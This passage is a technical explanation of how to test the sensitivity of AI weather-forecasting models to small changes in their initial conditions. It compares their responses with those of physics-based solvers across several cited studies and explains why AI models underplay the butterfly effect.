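The atmosphere is chaotic, so a physics-based model started from the altered state would also give a different forecast. The GenCast and FourCastNet studies didn't run one, so their results can't show how much of the change is the AI model's fault. GenCast's response looks suspicious because a temperature shift of 24.6 °C in two days is enormous for such a small alteration. But the usual accuracy of two-day forecasts doesn't rule out a strong response in the real atmosphere, because everyday measurement errors rarely line up with the most damaging pattern.

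To separate the two, a tester has to run both models from both states and compare how far each forecast moves, as the StablePDENet study did for single predictions. Suppose a change of size 0.01 doubles every day in the solver. After three days:

| Model | Doubling time | Response | Smallest possible error in the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver | 1 day | 0.08 | – |
| Fragile surrogate | 12 hours | 0.64 | 0.56 |
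| Sluggish surrogate | 2 days | 0.028 | 0.052 |

If only the surrogate's response were measured, the sluggish surrogate would appear to be the most robust, even more so than the solver. The comparison also has to end before the forecasts become unrelated, because after that the surrogate's and solver's responses both level off at the typical difference between two random weather states.

The responses can also match in size but not in direction, as on the Helmholtz problem. Li, Song and colleagues found that most of their surrogates spread nearby states by about the right amount but along the wrong spatial patterns. A coarser version of the solver got the patterns right much more often.

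Pu, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone*, studied 12 typhoons. They searched for the change in initial conditions that most affected a five-day forecast by FuXi, an AI weather model, and then made the same change in WRF, a physics-based model. They limited the size of the change to roughly the normal uncertainty in the estimated state of the atmosphere.

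Both models had predicted the track of Typhoon Chanthu to within 100 km. After the change, the predicted position moved by more than 1,400 km in both. The disturbance grew slightly less in WRF than in FuXi, but still more than any of the random changes or typical forecast errors that the team tried. Most of this sensitivity therefore seems to come from the weather situation rather than from FuXi. Without the WRF comparison, a tester could easily have reported a serious flaw in FuXi.

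The search made this outcome more likely in two ways. It maximised L1, which favours changes that affect both models, and its gradient left out detail finer than about 200 km, where surrogates and solvers often disagree. A search for the largest difference between FuXi and WRF might find real faults.

Testing a change on a second AI model takes less computation. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) adjusted 732 initial states to make GraphCast's forecasts more accurate. At four days, the adjustments cut GraphCast's error measure by 62%, but cut that of Huawei's Pangu-Weather by only 21%. Part of GraphCast's improvement probably came from compensating for its own faults. The gap between the models overstates this effect, because Pangu-Weather doesn't use some of the adjusted variables.

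### Models that respond too weakly

For very small input changes, the usual fault in AI weather models is too weak a response. In the real atmosphere, tiny disturbances grow very fast at small scales and then spread to larger ones (the butterfly effect), so each further reduction in the initial error improves the forecast less.

*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with two physics-based ones, ICON and PlaSim. In the physics-based models, the smallest disturbances grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two. In the AI models, disturbances of every size grew at the same slower rate, so one that started a thousand times smaller stayed about a thousand times smaller. For large disturbances, the two kinds of model behaved similarly, which fits the agreement between FuXi and WRF.

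Models that generate a range of forecasts have the same weakness. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) tests four recent ones and finds that errors spread correctly to larger scales, but very small errors grow too slowly at first.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute the missing growth to training data that leave out small, fast motions. They tested this on a simple chaotic system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones, using the same network design throughout. Networks trained only on the slow variables at long intervals forecast well but lacked the butterfly effect. Networks trained on every variable at every solver step showed rapid growth like the solver's, but their forecasts were about seven times worse.

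Pangu-Weather, which consists of separate networks with different time steps, showed the same trade-off. With the 24-hour network, forecasts stayed useful for 9.3 days and small disturbances grew slowly. With the 1-hour network, small disturbances grew almost as fast as in ICON, but forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. Some of that growth was unrealistic, because the 1-hour network produced too much variation at the smallest scales.

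A robustness score based on output change alone would rank the 24-hour network above both the 1-hour network and ICON. The 24-hour network would be the right choice for everyday forecasting, but the score wouldn't show that this network underestimates the effect of small errors. This matters when forecasters estimate uncertainty by starting many runs from slightly different states, because runs that stay too close together make the forecast look more certain than it is.

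Testing with random noise can give the same false reassurance. Winkler and Denhard (2025), in *Arnoldi Singular Vector perturbations for machine learning weather prediction*, note that the 24-hour Pangu-Weather network dampens noise. But when they searched for the patterns it was most sensitive to, they found changes that grew from the first step. A tester therefore needs to try both random changes and ones found by search, at several sizes, and run a physics-based model from the same states. With the smallest changes, rounding errors in the graphics processor can look like real growth, so the tester should repeat those runs at higher numerical precision.
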